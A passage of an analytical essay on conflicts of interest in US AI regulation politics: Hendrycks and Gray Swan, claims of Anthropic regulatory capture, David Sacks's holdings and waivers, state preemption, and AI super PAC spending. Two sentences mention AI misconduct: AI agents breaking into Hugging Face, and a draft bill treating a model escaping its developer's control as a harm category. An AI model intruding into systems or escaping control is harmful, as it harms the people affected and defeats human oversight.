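Gray Swan announced on the same day that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The announcement came two months before Newsom decided on the bill, and it meant Hendrycks would not profit from the company's shares if the bill became law. But he had owned the stake when he testified for the bill on 2 July. He also kept his friendships at the company and his position at CAIS, whose standing would have risen if the bill had passed.

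Hendrycks kept supporting the bill after he divested, which suggests that the shares were not his main reason. This is weak evidence, since few people reverse a public position within weeks. The comparison with a16z also favors Hendrycks less than it seems to, because he could sell one holding and keep his job, while a venture firm that sold all its AI shares would give up a large part of its business.

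### Does Anthropic want rules that hurt its rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. In July 2026 he said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He repeated the broader attack in September, and in November he called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

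Amodei had replied to the first accusation within a week. He wrote that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had backed SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller firms. Neither SB 53 nor SB 1047, the two California bills Anthropic had backed, put much of a burden on the typical startup, so Sacks's claim about damage to startups is weak when applied to those bills.

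Amodei's reply is less convincing about competitors. Anthropic loses a sale when a startup builds on a free open-weight model instead of paying for Anthropic's. In July, Sacks said that two American startups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and that calling such models stolen property would scare developers away from them. Anthropic would gain if that happened. The accusation that Chinese labs copied American models could still be true, even though Anthropic has an interest in it.

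Exemptions also do less for a fast-growing company. A challenger that passes SB 53's revenue threshold takes on duties that Anthropic has already organised itself to meet. A general slowdown, which Amodei called for in an essay, could help Anthropic more directly. In a response to that essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, the columnist Doescher (2026) argued that the company could not afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating.

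Karpf had criticized a16z just as harshly, and supports regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supports regulation but wanted someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The charge of regulatory capture therefore does not come only from people with money in Anthropic's rivals, and people can make it without opposing regulation.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the labs to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. This is a useful test, because slowing down alone would be a major sacrifice for Anthropic and therefore strong evidence of sincerity. Refusing is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a lab that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause by itself under some conditions.

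Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

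*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's draft bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

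The draft suggests that Anthropic's commercial interests shape its proposals, though not quite in the way Sacks described. Limits on the government's power to block models would help every leading lab, including OpenAI, and would not keep startups out. If this is regulatory capture, it looks more like a large company seeking rules it can accept than one trying to drive out small competitors.

### The safety movement turns on Anthropic

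CAIS, a safety group, publicly criticised Anthropic the day before the company's stock-market launch in November 2026, which suggests that safety groups, their donors and Anthropic do not form a single interest. *The MisAnthropic Statement* called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI safety, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

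*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, whereas Sacks holds the company responsible for too many of them. Both could be right if Anthropic wants safety laws that place little burden on it.

Signing the statement was probably against the interests of CAIS and other safety groups, since Anthropic's founders and staff may soon be among the largest donors in their field. Some other signers had less to lose. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival lab, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models. Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI when it launched in 2023. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic does not control the safety movement, but it does not show that everyone in the movement is free of conflicts of interest.

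### Scholars who distrust both kinds of money

Some researchers in AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased software and the treatment of low-paid data workers, object to both venture money and effective altruist money. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, argued in Wired in 2022 that the same wealthy circle was funding both the race to build powerful AI and the research that was supposed to make it safe. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced both efforts to a shared set of utopian ideas about the far future, which they said had roots in eugenics.

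The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that warnings of extinction help to sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. In their view, Andreessen and the people he calls doomers are promoting the same product, and both draw attention away from the people it already harms.

This criticism is mostly about which problems get studied, and on that point it is persuasive. The Cochrane reviewers thought that sponsors could influence medical research through the choice of question, and donors can influence AI safety research in the same way without altering any results. The criticism is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the risks themselves. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, whatever motives people had for warning about such attacks.

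The ethics scholars also have funders. Gebru's research institute started with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others, so anyone who trusts CAIS less because of its donors has some reason to trust the institute less too. Torres distrusts effective altruism but signed the statement that CAIS organised against Anthropic.

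## The fight over state AI laws: David Sacks and the super PACs

In 2025 the investors broadened their campaign from one Californian bill to all state regulation of AI. They wanted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

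### From a moratorium to an executive order

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and a16z had lobbied for the measure for months, so a16z was again on the same side as a Big Tech company.

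That November, Marc Andreessen had written, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." This is a better argument than most that the investors used against SB 1047, since fifty sets of rules would multiply compliance costs, which burden small companies most. It works well against Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which put duties on companies that merely use AI to make decisions about things like hiring and lending, but poorly against California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on the largest developers.

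In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The argument that state laws create a patchwork supports a national standard, but not a minimally burdensome one, because a strict national law would end the patchwork too.

So far no federal statute overrides the states' AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws by executive order. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, and EPIC replied that the agency has no such power either. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado's politicians had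 been arguing over the act since they passed it.

The proposals in Congress have become much narrower. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are still the areas that SB 53 covers. In November Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor" that would leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

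### David Sacks: an investor in office

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, is the hardest case in the dispute because he held public office and a large investment portfolio at the same time. He founded the venture firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and remained a general partner while advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. He argued several times for an executive order against state AI laws before Trump signed one.

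There is good reason to hold officials to stricter rules than investors who lobby. An investor has to persuade someone, who can take the investor's motive into account, while an official who shapes policy can put it into effect without persuading the public. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances unless they first obtain a waiver.

Sacks obtained more than one conflict-of-interest waiver. In March 2025 the White House counsel waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry" (quoted in The Lever), meaning rules for the whole industry rather than one company's case. Axios (2025) reported in June that Sacks was selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta, and that he and Craft had already sold about $200 million of crypto-related assets.

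Sacks and Craft kept many investments. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial filings, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also found 438 companies that the filings list as software or hardware makers but that promote themselves as AI businesses. The two groups must overlap, because they add up to 887, more than the total of 708. SFist (2025) describes many of the 449 as these self-described AI businesses, which fits the total, but Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* treats the 438 as additional.

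If all 438 are among the 449, the filings identify only 11 companies as AI businesses. The Times had a reasonable basis for counting the rest, but its total depends on how broadly one defines an AI company when nearly every startup claims to be one. The total shows that Sacks had a financial interest in AI policy, but not how much he stood to gain, because it counts his stakes without measuring their value.

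Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Clark's point about their effect is strong, because a waiver removes the threat of prosecution that would otherwise restrain an official. Clark also said the waivers were meant to let Sacks profit from the job, but their breadth is only weak evidence of that intent.

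Sacks's lawyers said the Times had wrongly tied his advisory role to profit, according to BitDegree's *David Sacks Battles New York Times*. They also disputed the newspaper's account of an AI event in July 2025, calling its sponsorship non-commercial. SFist reports that Sacks's podcast had planned to charge the event's sponsors $1 million each. Sacks said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth", and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict.

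Those sales were a real sacrifice, but Sacks sold shares in large companies such as Amazon and Meta and kept hundreds of stakes in smaller ones. Andreessen says a patchwork of state laws kills startups. If he is right, startups gain the most from an order against those laws, and Sacks kept the investments that his policy helped most.

The best-known example of a benefit to Craft, a Pentagon contract for the defence company Anduril, is less convincing. Craft owns part of Anduril, and the Trump administration's AI plan urged the Pentagon to work with American AI companies. In September 2025 Anduril announced the $159 million contract, for night-vision prototypes. But the company told the Times that its talks with the Army had begun before the plan came out, so the contract does little to show that Sacks's advice made money for Craft.

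Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, defended the arrangement. Shontell argued that the country needs advisers who understand AI, that such people will usually own shares in it, and that a man worth about $2 billion is unlikely to have gone to Washington for the money. The first two points are fair. But the government can hire an expert and still require the expert to sell or to stay out of some decisions. The point about wealth also cuts both ways, because a man who doesn't need the money can more easily afford to give up the shares. (Stakes in venture funds are hard to sell quickly, which is a better excuse.)

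Congress had loosened the rules for temporary advisers like Sacks on the understanding that they would serve at most 130 days a year. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight Democratic and independent members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. Craft had said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The count was not public, so nobody outside the government could check it.

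Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, fought Sacks's policies and complained that Sacks ignored public safety. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he told NPR. This is a stronger argument than the conflict of interest because it would still apply if Sacks sold all his investments.

### Innovation Council Action

Sacks has since left that post and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). In March 2026 he endorsed Innovation Council Action, a new lobby group that promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections to support Trump's AI agenda. In *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found a Utah company filing that names three directors. Two are Mark Woolway, the president of Craft Ventures, and Brian Murray, its chief operating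 officer. The third appears to be a fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance.

Craft answered that it neither funds the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Nothing in the filing contradicts this. But two of the group's three directors are senior executives at the same firm, so it can hardly count as a separate voice, and it has repeated Sacks's warnings of "regulatory capture". Still, its influence is easy to exaggerate. Hashim could find no trace of the $100 million, and the group dissolved its election committee before raising or spending anything, though it did register a lobbyist in October.

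### Who pays for Leading the Future

The investors put much more money into super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that it set out to defeat candidates who favor stricter rules. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

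Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z also funded. Fairshake raised a huge sum and spent it opposing a few critics and helping friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future likewise has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

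Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave the main super PAC $12.5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Their gifts made up $50 million of the $50.3 million it reported raising that year. By November 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their gifts to $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

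Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections in 2025. Meta can afford its own legal bills, so its spending seems to reflect a general dislike of state regulation more than concern for small companies.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First, a rival network, backs candidates in both parties who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and is its only publicly known donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that the nonprofit started a $15 million campaign in July to win over conservatives.

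*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit not use it on elections. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Even if none of that money came from Anthropic, the condition means less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigns. Anthropic deserves the same suspicion here as a16z, because it is paying to help elect the people who will write its rules.

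### Announced, raised and spent

Reports of the money often mix up what a group announced, what it received and what it spent on races.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Leading the Future's announced total by spring 2026, with its nonprofits | Axios |
| About $75 million | What its main super PAC reported raising from August 2025 to March 2026 | NOTUS and Axios |
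| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to groups on both sides, by September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

The third figure comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center. Nonprofits, which disclose little, probably account for much of the gap between the first two figures. Some of the rest may be pledges. Leading the Future announced a total of $125 million for 2025, then reported $25 million of new money in the next quarter, but its announced total rose by only about $15 million, so the earlier total probably included gifts that had not yet arrived.

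Spending counts also differ, mostly because trackers disagree about which groups belong to the AI fight. For Alex Bores's New York primary, Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two main networks, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, included other groups that favor regulation. Totals grow over time, and counts limited to congressional races leave out state races like those Meta spends on.

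By late June, groups favoring regulation had outspent Leading the Future's side by nearly $28 million to $22 million. But according to Rogelberg's figures, $19 million of the $28 million went to the Bores race, compared with only $8 million of the $22 million. Everywhere else, Leading the Future's side was ahead by about $14 million to $9 million. Its main super PAC also had far more in reserve at the end of June, with $31.5 million compared with about $2 million for Public First's three super PACs combined.

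### The Bores race and the November results

Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for an open seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the AI companies on election night.

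Leading the Future opposed a congressional candidate who had helped write an AI law, and the candidate lost to Lasher, who has much the same views. The group's spending may not have caused the defeat, since observers expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now know that they might face similar spending, and if this deters them, the effect wouldn't appear in any election result. But they also know from Public First's $15 million that help is available.

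Leading the Future was more cautious in the autumn. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were sure to win. Such spending can earn the winner's goodwill even though it can't change the result. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, in a good year for Democrats. In October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

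### What the spending shows about motive

Signing an open letter takes almost no money or effort, so a signature is weak evidence of how much the signer cares. Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million shows that they care a great deal, but not why, because people who sincerely believed that state laws would ruin American AI might spend just as much.

If overriding state laws raised the value of a16z's $90 billion by 1%, the holdings would gain $900 million, and the partners' 20% share would be $180 million. The donations would then pay for themselves only if they raised the chance of preemption by about 28 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a super PAC. If the gain were 5%, fewer than 6 points would be enough. Nobody outside the firm knows which figure is closer, so the size of the donations doesn't show whether the motive was greed or conviction.

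The investors say they are protecting startups, yet Leading the Future spent more on Bores's race than on any other, and his law targeted the largest developers. That spending fits the interests of OpenAI, whose president is a major donor, better than those of a small startup. It could also fit a sincere belief that one state's law leads to broader ones elsewhere.

Some of the advertisements against Bores had nothing to do with AI safety. They attacked his past job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Joe Lonsdale, another of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir. Unlike a16z's letter to Senator Wiener, an advertisement about immigration gives voters no argument about AI to check, and they may not realise that the people paying for it care about AI.

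Online readers may also have mistaken paid advocacy for independent opinion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, mostly without disclosing it. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns against the industry, and its evidence of payment is largely circumstantial.

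### What voters think

A group opposed to AI rules might prefer to advertise on other subjects because the rules poll well. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80% of Americans chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, over developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who invests in AI, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that answer. The question also stated the tradeoff, which makes the result more credible. But it didn't cover any particular law or whether Washington or the states should write the rules, so it can't settle the argument over preemption.

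Other polls measure unease more than support for any policy. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, but their main reasons were the environment and quality of life, which don't imply a view on SB 53.

Few voters treat AI as a priority, either. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues in 2026. AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th.
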